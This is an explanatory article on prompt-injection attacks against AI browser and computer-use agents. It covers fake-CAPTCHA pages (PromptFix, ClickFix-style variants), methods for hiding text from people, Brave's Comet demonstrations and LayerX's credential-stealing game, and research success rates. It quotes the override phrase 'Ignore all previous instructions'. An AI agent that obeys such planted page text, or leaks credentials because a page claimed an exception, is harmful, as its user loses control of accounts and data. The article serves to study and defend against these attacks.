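# Invisible-text and fake-CAPTCHA attacks on AI browser agents

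## What are these attacks, and where did they come from?

An AI browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a person's behalf. Attackers can build pages that target the agent rather than the person, and some of these pages imitate a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human. The page contains instructions for the agent, often in invisible text that the agent receives but a person looking at the screen does not see. An agent that follows those instructions may press a button, save a file or, if it is able to, run a command on its user's computer.

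The security company Guardio staged a case of this kind and described it in *Scamlexity*. A person receives a message that seems to come from their doctor's office, with a link to recent blood test results, and asks their agent to deal with it. The link opens a page with a checkbox. Invisible text on the page describes the check as a special one that an AI may solve for its user by clicking a button. The agent clicks the button, which downloads a file to the computer. The file was harmless, and there was no real victim.

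### How an agent works through a task

Akamai's *What are Agentic Browsers?* outlines how a browser agent works. The user states a goal in ordinary language, a language model divides it into smaller web tasks, and the agent carries them out on real pages, then reports back or completes a purchase or booking. The agent carries out these tasks in a loop. Software around the model collects the current page and passes it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a particular button. The software performs that action in the browser, the page changes, and the software collects it again. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or hands a step to the user.

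Another of Guardio's tests shows this loop. The company set up a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet searched the page's HTML for the right buttons, moved from page to page, put the watch in the cart, and filled in a saved address and card number without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. When the purchase went through, one instruction from the user had led to a series of actions on pages that somebody else controlled, and the content of each page had helped determine the next action.

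These agents are now ordinary consumer products. Comet had reached phones and desktop computers by spring 2026, according to AI Central's *Open sesame*. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, an extension that adds an agent to Google's browser, had passed seven million downloads, and OpenAI released a Chrome extension for its coding agent Codex on 8 May 2026. Much of the appeal of Comet and Claude in Chrome is that they can act inside services where the user is already logged in. An attacker who can steer the agent may therefore not need the user's password.

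A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop, including programs outside the browser such as a terminal, where people type commands to the operating system. A browser agent that follows a malicious page's instructions can do only what a browser can do, while a computer-use agent can also copy a command from the page into the terminal and run it. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) criticised some existing security tests for ignoring attacks that span the web and the operating system, and built a test environment that combines the two. The weakness does not seem to be limited to one supplier. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports similar vulnerable behaviour across systems and traces it to shared design patterns, though the systems' makers keep the details confidential.

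The two types are harder to tell apart in coding assistants. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers five of these tools with built-in browsers. In Cursor, for example, the agent that reads a web page in the built-in browser can also ask to run commands on the developer's machine.

### Why text on a page can act as an instruction

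Security researchers call the underlying weakness indirect prompt injection. Somebody places instructions in content that an AI system processes, and the system follows them although its user never gave them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot's own interface. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* distinguishes the two by where the text comes from. In the indirect form, the text comes from a website, an email or another outside source and enters the model's context window, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output.

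These attacks are possible because the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the words on the page all end up in the same context window. Labels can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than a stranger's web page. But training only makes the model more likely to do so, and a sentence from the page can still shape the output as a sentence from the user does. Guardio attributes this to the model's inability to fully separate instructions from regular content.

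Telling the agent to disregard anything on a web page that looks like an instruction would not help much, since pages consist largely of instructions. "Enter your date of birth", "choose a seat" and "click here to continue" are all requests from someone other than the user, and an agent that ignored them could not book a flight. The agent has to comply with most of what it reads and still recognise the request that does not serve its user. A fake verification page is hard to recognise because real ones also require visitors to complete a small step before going on.

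*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several agentic browsers, from spreading false information to leaking data between sites, and names inadequate isolation as the root cause. The paper compares the attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two old techniques in which a hostile page exploits the trust between a user's browser and another website. Web developers spent years building defences against both. The two diagnoses are compatible. The model's difficulty with mixed text can lead an agent to make a mistake, and weak isolation can let a mistake on one site harm the user on another.

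### CAPTCHAs, and the scam that grew around them

Hackread's *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack* describes a CAPTCHA as "a security check meant to prove a user isn't a robot". Website owners use it to keep out automated programs, which might otherwise open accounts in bulk or copy a site's contents. A browser agent is itself an automated program, so the usual solution is for it to stop and ask its user to solve the check. Guardio writes that the agent in its test should have done this. Security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* that Anthropic's Claude is trained to return control to the user at a CAPTCHA.

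Criminals were using fake CAPTCHAs against people well before anyone tried them on agents. In a ClickFix scam, a fake check or error message persuades a person to paste and run a malicious command. Rehberger describes the common form, which goes roughly like this.

1. The person follows a link in an email, or visits a legitimate website into which attackers have inserted their own content.
2. A box appears asking whether the visitor is human, with a button to press.
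3. The click triggers a script that silently places a command on the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copied text.
4. New instructions appear, presented as the rest of the check. On Windows they ask the visitor to open the Run box with a keyboard shortcut, paste, and press Enter. Versions for macOS and Linux exist as well.
5. The command runs. Typically it fetches malware from the attacker's server and starts it.

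To the visitor this looks like a slightly tedious verification. The visitor has in fact typed an attacker's command into their own machine.

ClickFix avoids many of the warnings that people associate with dangerous downloads. According to researchers cited in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), operating systems hold back a program from the internet until the user approves it. In ClickFix, the browser has no program to save. The page passes only a line of text to the clipboard, and the person then runs it with a tool that came with the system. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) adds that the final malware is often "fileless", meaning that legitimate Windows components load it straight into memory and it seldom reaches the disk as a Windows program file. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company,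 also notes that the method relies on trusted system tools and leaves limited evidence for investigators. Security software can still block the page, the command or the malware, and the available statistics come from such blocks.

Recorded Future's analysts tracked five separate groups of ClickFix activity going back to at least May 2024, including some that impersonated the accounting software QuickBooks and the travel site Booking.com. According to *ClickFix Attacks*, from the University of Florida's IT department, ClickFix attacks tied to phishing emails grew fourfold between May 2024 and May 2025.

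The longest data series comes from the security company ESET and shows a sharp rise followed by a steep fall. ESET (2025) reported that ClickFix attacks had risen by more than 500%, making ClickFix the second most common attack method after phishing and nearly 8% of all the attacks ESET blocked. TechRadar's *ClickFix fake error message malware spikes over 500%* puts the rise at 517% since the second half of 2024. Fake-CAPTCHA pages had been an important channel for Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. An international operation disrupted Lumma in May 2025. In the second half of that year, ESET's detection for such pages "nearly vanished" from its data, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*.

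Most recently, ESET (2026) found that its products' detections of these fake pages grew by 108% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, which ESET counts as December 2025 to May 2026. The growth started from a low base, and ESET notes that detections remained below the level of the early-2025 boom. ESET also thinks the attack is probably more common than this count suggests, because the count leaves out detections of the attack's later stages. The figure doesn't measure how many people ran the command, and it doesn't cover AI agents.

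### A click, a download and running code

Reports on attacks against agents often run together events with very different consequences, and it is worth keeping them apart.

A click means that the agent has activated something on a page. Help Net Security lists it as a basic rule of a standalone browser that a web page by itself cannot run commands on the visitor's computer. The effects of a click therefore normally stay within the browser and the accounts open in it, but a click can still complete a payment, send an email or share a private file. Attacks related to ClickFix can also take over people's accounts without getting them to run anything. ESET describes a variant called ConsentFix, in which victims paste a web address containing a sign-in code into a fake verification page, and the attackers use that code to enter their Microsoft accounts.

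Security researchers call it a drive-by download when a file reaches the disk without the user meaning to download it. A website can place a file in the Downloads folder with no click and no permission, according to Forever Security research reported by Help Net Security. But a malicious program in that folder does nothing until a person or another program starts it.

Code execution means the attacker's program or command runs, usually with the same rights as the user. It can then read files, steal stored passwords or install software that stays on the machine. A click or a download alone is not code execution.

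Guardio's blood-test demonstration ended with a file download. The company writes that the file could just as easily have been malware, planted without the user's knowledge. Malware could have reached the disk this way, but the demonstration doesn't show whether it would have run. ClickFix attacks on people don't need a downloaded program to get started, because the victim copies a command from the page and runs it in the operating system, which a computer-use agent can also do.

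Some coding agents treat a plain text file with a particular name as instructions, but the operating system's check on downloaded programs does not apply to text files. Forever Security found that Codex could install an attacker's software when working in a Downloads folder that contained such a file.

### From ClickFix to attacks on agents

On 15 May 2025 Rehberger presented AI ClickFix, showing a computer-use agent that pasted a command from a fake check into a terminal and ran it. Guardio followed in August 2025 with its blood-test page, an attack it named PromptFix, which The Hacker News' *Experts find AI browsers can be tricked* (2025) covered that month. On 3 March 2026 the security company Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix. In one example, described in Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a calendar invitation led Comet to read files on the user's computer and send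 them to an attacker. On 29 October 2026 Help Net Security reported a flaw that Forever Security had found in Cursor, which let a command hidden behind a button on a web page run on the developer's computer after a single approving keypress. The flaw had been patched on 1 October.

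## How can a page tell an agent something that a person cannot see?

A person sees a web page as the browser draws it, but the software around an agent's model often reads the page's code, or a description of the page that the browser keeps for other programs. These sources can include text that doesn't appear on the screen, so an attacker can hide text there for the agent to receive.

### Three ways to take in a page

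*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts browser agents' inputs into structured text, screenshots and combinations of the two. Structured text can come from the page code or the accessibility tree, which differ enough to treat separately.

Page code means the HTML that a website sends and the structure that the browser builds from it (the DOM). Besides what the browser needs to draw the page, it holds a good deal that the browser may never draw, such as closed menus, untriggered error messages, and programmers' notes. The full code can be very long, so an agent's software may pass on a shortened version or only the extracted text. Some extraction tools collect all the text in the code, while others collect only the text the browser has laid out on the page, which leaves out closed menus.

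The accessibility tree is the browser's text description of a page's elements, made for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each element's role, name and state. For example, it might list a checkbox named "I am human" that is not ticked. The list is compact and gives the agent a precise way to refer to the element it should click. It also contains descriptions that sighted visitors never see.

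A model that can process images can work directly from a screenshot of the page. A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, but the model may pick up text too faint for most people to notice. A screenshot is also a still image, whereas a person watching the screen sees the page change.

Many agents combine these inputs. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested three research agents. One received the accessibility tree, another received the tree and a screenshot, and the third received a screenshot and simplified HTML. An agent with two inputs receives hidden text if either one contains it.

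Suppose a page has a heading, a checkbox and a harmless sentence about a library. The page's author has made the sentence white on a white background.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A person looking at the screen | The heading "Quick check" and an empty box next to the words "I am human" |
| A text extractor | "Quick check. I am human. The library closes at five." |
| The accessibility tree | Heading: "Quick check". Checkbox: "I am human", not ticked. Text: "The library closes at five." |
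| A screenshot model | A picture of the heading, the empty box and its label |

The text extractor and the accessibility tree both drop the colour of the letters. A model that works from either one receives the library sentence as ordinary text, with no indication that visitors can't see it.

### Where the text can hide

White text is one of several ways to hide instructions on a page, and the method determines which agents receive them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted injected instructions on web pages and sorted them by how they were hidden.

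The most direct method is a styling rule that tells the browser not to display an element. Websites often use such rules, for example to hide a menu until somebody opens it. An agent that receives the raw code still gets the text, but a screenshot does not contain it, and neither does text extraction that follows the browser's layout. The accessibility tree normally leaves it out as well, because a screen reader should not read out a closed menu. The paper reports 281 injections of this kind on 270 pages. A page can also make an element fully transparent. The browser still lays the element out, so its text usually stays in the accessibility tree but does not show in a screenshot. Only 20 injections used transparency.

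The most common method was to make the text colour match or nearly match the background, with 2,397 injections on 1,463 pages. Text extractors and the accessibility tree still pass this text on, as in the library example. A screenshot shows no trace of it if the colours match exactly, but may show a faint one if they are only close. The paper's count includes all text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Much pale grey text below that ratio is still legible, so some of these injections were probably faint rather than invisible. Another 1,358 injections used letters no more than one pixel high. Text-based agents receive these too, while a person or a screenshot model gets at most a speck.

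An author can also position text far outside the visible area of the page. Web developers do this to give screen-reader users an explanation that sighted visitors don't need, so the accessibility tree keeps the text. Agents that read code or extracted text also receive it, but a screenshot of the visible area does not include it.

Comments are notes that programmers leave for one another in a page's code. The browser does not display them or add them to the accessibility tree, and ordinary text extraction skips them. An instruction in a comment therefore reaches an agent only if the agent's software gives it the code itself.

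Web developers write image descriptions and accessibility labels so that a screen reader can announce what a picture shows or what a button does. This text appears in both the accessibility tree and the raw code. Simple text extraction usually misses it because the code stores it as properties of an element rather than as text on the page. Screenshots don't show it unless a picture fails to load. A blind visitor using a screen reader would hear an instruction hidden there, but someone looking at the page would not see it.

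Faint text inside an image exists only as pixels, so an agent that works from code or the accessibility tree does not receive it. A model that processes the image may still be able to read it. *MIRAGE* (2026) also attacks agents through images, by altering patches of a picture on the page. It describes rival attacks that lay text over a page as highly conspicuous to people, and its own patches as much harder to spot. It bases this on a comparison of example pictures, and acknowledges that the patches can become noticeable on a plain, light background.

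No single hiding place works on every agent. An attacker who knows which agent a victim uses can hide the instruction where that agent will read it. Otherwise, the attacker can put the same instruction in several places on the page.

### Two demonstrations on Comet

In 2025, two employees of the browser company Brave showed that both text and images could carry hidden instructions into a consumer product, Perplexity's Comet. Brave was building its own browser agent at the time and examined Comet for comparison, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

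The first demonstration, described in Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* (20 August 2025), hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and pressed Comet's summarise button, Comet passed part of the page, including the hidden comment, to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. The agent then followed the comment's instructions with no further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail to read the code, and posted both the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use these to take over the Perplexity account.

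The attacker in this scenario doesn't need a website, because anyone can post a comment on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated only the spoiler tag, but they also name white text and HTML comments as possible hiding places.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity had a first fix in place two days later. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, but after publishing its findings, Brave added a note that further testing had shown it was not fully fixed.

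The second demonstration hid instructions in an image. Comet let users take a screenshot of a website and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on 21 October 2025, wrote the instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet extracted the words and acted on them. The researchers suspect that separate text-recognition software read the image, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. A filter that inspects only a page's text would have missed the instructions because they were part of the image.

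Each demonstration proves that the attack was possible in one product at one time, but neither includes a success rate. The second also required the user to take a screenshot of the right page, which most visitors would have no reason to do.

### Injections in accessibility labels

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, April 2025) is an older and more systematic test of how often attacks succeed. It is a framework that inserts attacks into existing tests of AI agents. In its web tests, neither the user nor the agent is malicious, but an attacker has bought advertising space on a site the agent visits. The attacker hides instructions in a banner advertisement's image description or accessibility label, or in pop-up content that the agent receives but a human visitor does not see.

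The agents read the accessibility tree and received no screenshots, so the instructions were certain to be in a form they could read. The researchers gave them 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit and 192 on a mock online shop. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the attack worked. The rates on the Reddit copy without any defence were as follows.

| Model | Banner | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|
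| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 88.5% |

With both advertisements on the page, the rate reached 98.2% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rates were lower on the shop site, where banners succeeded in 25.0% to 40.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. The pop-up's rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 42.7% there, about half its rate on the other site. That difference is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

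These were also weak agents by later standards. Without any attack, GPT-4o completed 21.2% of the Reddit tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.3%. The rates are for models available in early 2025, and AI companies have since released several newer generations.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried two defences. Llama Guard, a small model that screens text for unsafe content, made little difference, and banners still succeeded against GPT-4o in 76.3% of the Reddit tasks. Using GPT-4o as a judge that stopped the run when it detected an attack reduced the attack success rate on those tasks to zero. However, the agents also completed none of the attacked tasks, because the judge stopped every run.

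### When the screen itself is misleading

A screenshot can also leave out something important. In clickjacking, which attackers used against people long before agents existed, a click on a visible element lands on a hidden one.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* describes a test by Microsoft researchers on OpenAI's agent Operator. They built a blog page with a button for entering the blog and lined it up with a hidden form from another site, where the user was logged in. When the user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, it clicked the only visible button, and the click submitted a simulated payment. The page needed no hidden instruction because the button already matched the user's request. This was a single demonstration without a success rate, and OpenAI has since added protections.

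A page can also change while the model is working out its next action, which can turn a correct decision into a wrong click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Their attacker controls only the web page and injects no instructions. In one test, a subscription window appears over the link to an article just before the agent clicks. In another, a ticket costs $500 when the agent checks it against the user's $600 limit, but $700 when the agent buys it.

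All ten agents failed when a price or another value changed, or when a step, such as a CAPTCHA with a countdown, expired before they finished it. Three agents resisted layout changes because they click on a particular element in the page code. The other seven click at a position on the screen, where a different element may have appeared. Instructing one of these seven to watch for page changes did not measurably improve its results. A program that checked for changes immediately before each click stopped every attack in the test, though it left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

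On a full desktop, Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks, ranging from about 3 to 13 seconds. In one of Xu's attacks, a completely transparent layer covers the page during this delay and catches the click. The layer caught the click in all 45 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, all 45 with Qwen3.6-plus and 91.1% of those with GPT-4o. Because the screen looks identical before and after the layer appears, a defence that compared screenshots intercepted practically none of these attacks.

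Xu's attack, however, requires code that is already running in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious browser extension, and an attacker with that much access has other ways to do harm. Jiang's attacker needs only a page that the agent visits, so those results are more relevant to a fake verification page, even though Jiang tested research and open-source agents rather than the large companies' consumer products.

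### What hiding the text achieves

An agent obeys hidden instructions because its input mixes page content with the user's request, which happens with visible text too. In the library example, the text extractor and the accessibility tree pass on the same words whether the letters are white or black, so the colour cannot affect what a model does if it receives only this text.

Some agents have followed instructions in plain view. Alongside the screenshot attack, Chaikin and Sahib tested Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but trusted a page's visible content, so hiding the text seems to have made the attack harder. Asking Fellou to go to a website was enough to expose it to the instructions there.

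Kara and colleagues used a visible pop-up that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to an unrelated site. Across 112 tasks, the agent clicked the button in 97.3% of them when it ran on GPT-4o, 98.2% on GPT-OSS and 86.6% on Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers thought the agent should have reported at once that the task could not be done, but the best of the three models did this in only 15 tasks. The click rates are similar to those for the hidden pop-ups in *DoomArena*, but the agents, tasks and attack wording all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of hiding. None of these studies tested the same instruction on the same page both visible and hidden, so it remains unclear how much visibility matters for agents that also receive a screenshot.

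Hiding the text keeps people from noticing the attack. Someone who watches the agent work sees an ordinary checkbox and has no reason to step in. On a site the attacker does not own, visitors and moderators are less likely to report a comment they cannot read. Hiding helps less when nobody is watching the agent. It also carries a risk for the attacker, because software can remove invisible text before the model receives the page.

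The user may also notice signs of an attack afterwards, in the agent's report. In the Reddit tests by Boisvert and colleagues, the agents never completed both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so after a successful attack an attentive user would have seen that their own task was not done. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls a successful injection covert if the agent's final answer shows no trace of it, and finds that this depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the injected one. An attack designed to make the agent return had the highest covert success rate on all four models tested. The agents in that study used software tools in single exchanges rather than browsing the web, and a user might still discover the attack over a longer conversation.

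## Why would an agent believe a fake verification page?

An agent that receives hidden text may still ignore it. Developers train their models to resist commands from web pages, and some also give their agents rules about CAPTCHAs. Guardio's PromptFix page got past such a rule by giving the agent a reason to conclude that the rule did not apply.

### The PromptFix page

In Guardio's scenario, a scammer poses as the victim's doctor's office and sends a message with a link to "recent blood test results". The victim asks an AI browser to handle it. The agent follows the link to a page with a CAPTCHA, which looks to a person like a harmless checkbox. The page also has a text box that Guardio made invisible with simple styling rules. Its text becomes part of the model's input when the agent processes the page.

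The demonstration shows that such a page can work, but not how often. Guardio reported mixed results from several runs of its fake Walmart test but gave no such breakdown for PromptFix, so the agent may have clicked every time or only once in many attempts. Guardio also sells protection against online scams and praises its own detection software in the same report, so it had a commercial interest in an alarming result.

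Guardio also doesn't describe how the agent responded to the same checkbox without hidden text, or with hidden text that directly ordered it to click instead of telling a story. An agent that clicks most checkboxes might have clicked this one anyway.

### Why the page needs an exception

Guardio says the agent was programmed to make the usual hand-off at a CAPTCHA, but cites no documentation from the browser's developer. Rehberger describes Claude's training in similar terms. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source browser agent Agent-E comes with a caution against login and CAPTCHA requests. Several agents therefore seem to have some rule of this kind, though the rules may differ in wording and strictness.

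Agents hand over CAPTCHAs for reasons besides being unable to solve them. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. The models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, while two human testers averaged 94.1%. A much smaller model the researchers trained for the purpose solved 71.7%. The researchers also point out that one failed CAPTCHA can stop the rest of the agent's task.

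The PromptFix page required only a single click, much less than a real puzzle would. The agent could already click, so the attacker only had to make this CAPTCHA look like one that the rule didn't cover.

A web page has no authority to grant that exception. The rule comes from the agent's developer, and it would be useless if any website could waive it for itself. A new cashier could make a similar mistake if a customer said that refunds no longer needed the manager's signature. The customer might be right, but they would benefit from the change and the claim is about the shop's own rules. The cashier can check with the manager, just as the agent can ask its user, which the rule already required.

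The story also presents the click as part of the user's request. The user wants the test results, and the CAPTCHA appears to block them, so clicking seems like the way to finish the task. Guardio says it aimed the story at the agent's basic design goal of helping its user quickly, completely and without hesitation.

### Persuasion instead of override

Earlier prompt injections often tried to override the user's request. According to Guardio, they typically opened with "Ignore all previous instructions", followed by something malicious. Such an order openly conflicts with what the user wants, and it is a recognisable pattern that developers can train a model to resist or write a filter to catch. The PromptFix text leaves the user's task in place and adds a harmful step to it, so it doesn't openly conflict with the request.

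Guardio borrowed this approach from scams against people, and another of its tests suggests that attackers may not need to adapt those scams. The company sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page, presumably written for people, that had been online for several days. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. Because the user never saw the sender's address, they had less chance to notice the scam than someone reading the email themselves.

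### Requests that fit the task

If the story works because it fits the user's task, attacks should succeed more often when their requests resemble that task. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) provide early evidence for this in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, though the models they tested are now several generations old. They showed pop-ups to agents working on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Each pop-up had a headline, an instruction to click in a particular place, and the word "OK", as on a button.

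On average across five models and three set-ups, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The clicks had no effect, so the pop-up could return at the next step and be counted again within the same task. The pop-up's headline was a shortened version of the user's own request, which a real attacker would rarely know. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, also object that agents could not dismiss the pop-ups even by clicking to close them, which would have inflated the rate.

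The study's internal comparisons are more useful than its average. Zhang and colleagues kept the instruction to click and changed the headline. They used GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the web tasks. The table shows the share of steps in which the agent clicked.

| Headline | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, screenshot and text | Web, screenshot and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request, shortened | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
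| A guess at the user's request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| A virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |

On the web tasks, GPT-4o received an instruction to click in all three cases but almost never followed it under a virus warning. But the desktop agent that worked only from screenshots clicked the virus warnings nearly as often as the matching headlines. The researchers thought it was trying to deal with the virus before continuing with its task. The agents clicked pop-ups with no text in at most 3.7% of steps, so they were reacting to the words rather than the box.

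Wu and colleagues tested whether agents could be persuaded without prompt injection. They used scammers' tactics, such as a trusted name, a deadline, a reward, or an extra step in a form. In one example, an agent was completing a survey when a pop-up asked for identity verification. The agent entered and submitted the user's personal information without warning the user.

The study tested five open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 500 tasks in shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. The attack tried to make the agent grant a permission, download an untrusted file, or disclose personal or more sensitive data. It succeeded in 67.5% of the tasks on average, and in 69.9% of those involving a download. Agent-E's caution about logins and CAPTCHAs did not seem to help, since the attack succeeded against it 70.6% of the time. However, the tasks were not designed around CAPTCHAs,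 so they did not test that caution directly.

The researchers also varied how well the harmful step fitted the user's request and whether the page contradicted facts the agent already had, such as a bank's real web address. The average success rates were as follows.

| The harmful step | Page contradicts known facts | Page does not contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the request | 53.4% | 55.4% |
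| Seems to fit, but goes too far | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Fits the request | 81.0% | Not counted as an attack |

The success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when a step seemed to fit the request than when it conflicted with the request. Contradicting known facts lowered the rate by only two or three points. The agents' actions therefore depended much more on whether a step seemed to belong to the task than on whether the page's claims were true. Fake-CAPTCHA attacks exploit this by attaching a false claim to a step that the task seems to need.

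In a smaller experiment, the user asked the agent to register for course A, and the registration form ended with a harmful extra step. Only one sentence on the page varied. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time when the sentence presented the step as part of registering for course A, 48.4% when it mentioned course B instead, and 55.0% when there was no sentence. Even when the page described the step as optional, the agents completed it in 65.0% of cases. The page's wording often appeared in the agents' logs as the reason for the action.

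The percentages all match whole numbers out of twelve, so each agent probably had only about a dozen attempts with each wording. The 30-point difference between courses A and B is still unlikely to be chance. The difference between course B and no sentence is about four attempts out of sixty, which could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues built these simplified pages themselves, but they also tried four attacks on copies of pages from 26 real websites, where the success rate was 12.4% lower. They attribute the drop to agents struggling with the more complex pages, for example by clicking the wrong element or crashing, rather than to better resistance to the attacks.

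### Who seems to be asking

An agent may also comply because a request appears to come from someone entitled to make it. Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that used a trusted name and left everything else unchanged. The attacks' success fell by 14.3% on average and by 30.8% for Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had logged compliance with government regulations as its reason for the harmful step. Without the word "government" on the page, it logged instead that it should not disclose personal information.

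Models differ in how readily they accept such a claim. Ding and colleagues ran 50 desktop tasks in which a pop-up appeared while the agent was working. Another AI model wrote each pop-up to suit the task on the screen. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove the programs Vim and Thunderbird from a list of favourites. A pop-up then appeared with a message that the change was blocked and a button labelled "Authorize".

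Claude Opus 4.5 described the pop-up as potentially malicious, ignored it and continued with the real menu. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the pop-up as a genuine security check and clicked the button. Each model did the same in all three runs. Across the 50 tasks, Sonnet clicked the pop-up in 94% and Opus in 44%. A task counted as a failure if the agent clicked in any of its three runs, so the rates for a single attempt would be somewhat lower. Six open-source models failed in 92% to 100% of the tasks.

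Of the study's 12 categories of harm, pop-ups produced the largest difference between the two Claude models. Ding and colleagues attribute this to how the models reasoned about where on-screen content came from. In another case, Opus concluded that a window was not a genuine Chrome message, while Sonnet tended to accept such windows as genuine. Asking where the content came from would also have been useful on Guardio's page, where the supposed permission to solve the CAPTCHA came from the website itself. But Opus still failed in almost half the tasks, so asking this question doesn't guarantee the right answer.

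### When the check comes in the middle of a task

A fake verification page usually appears after the agent has started working, and agents may be less careful by then. In the 250 tasks without pop-ups, when either of the two Claude models refused, it almost always did so at the first step. Ding and colleagues suggest that once a task passes this initial check, the model rarely reconsiders whether it is harmful. There are exceptions, since Opus dismissed the "Authorize" pop-up at its fourth step.

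A single step can also look harmless when the model doesn't have the full request. Some systems use one model to plan a task and another to carry out the steps. Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused when working alone but not when carrying out another model's plan. When they repeated these tasks, attacks succeeded in 27.9% of them if Sonnet received the user's original request and 79.1% if it received the planner's list of small steps instead. An instruction to click a checkbox, seen on its own, would give a model even less reason to refuse.

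The security company LayerX showed how a page can change, over several steps, what an agent treats as acceptable. The company named the attack BioShocking, after the video game BioShock, whose main character accepts a false reality. The user opens a page with a puzzle game and asks the agent to play. The first question is the sum of two and two. The agent answers four, which the game marks as wrong, and then finds that the game accepts five.

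Once the agent gives this answer, the game directs it to another page, where it must copy the contents of a text box. The link leads to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copies login credentials from the account, passes them to the attacker, then answers the final question and wins the game. Everything it needs to do this is in the game's visible text.

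LayerX reports that all six tools it tested copied the credentials: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX prepared for the test. The company also claims that the method could install malware, but the demonstration ran no code. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made, so this is evidence that each product could fail, but not that it usually did.

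The results may also describe older versions of these products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the attack on 24 June, but LayerX had reported it to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. By LayerX's account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, and the other three did not reply. Android Authority (2026) reported on 30 June that most of the companies had not yet fixed it.

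BioShocking has no CAPTCHA, but it resembles PromptFix. Both attacks present the page as a place where the usual rules don't apply and require the agent to take a harmful action to complete the user's task.

### Confusion or misjudgement?

These failures have two plausible explanations, and Guardio's report contains elements of both. One is that the model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from other text in its input. If this were the whole problem, the agent should follow an order on a page whether or not it suits the task. It should usually not take a harmful step that the page doesn't order, and better reasoning about the request should make little difference.

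The other explanation is misjudgement, where the model treats the text as part of a web page but wrongly accepts a request that looks reasonable. If so, an attack's success should depend on how well the request fits the task and who seems to be making it. Scams written for people should also work on agents, and models that reason better about where a request comes from should resist more often.

Chaikin and Sahib's Reddit demonstration is better explained by confusion. The user asked Comet only for a summary, yet the agent opened their email and posted a login code in public. It is hard to see how either action could have looked like a reasonable part of summarising a page. In some similar cases from Zhang and colleagues' pop-up study, the agent described the correct next step in its written reasoning without mentioning the pop-up, but then followed the pop-up's instructions on where to click.

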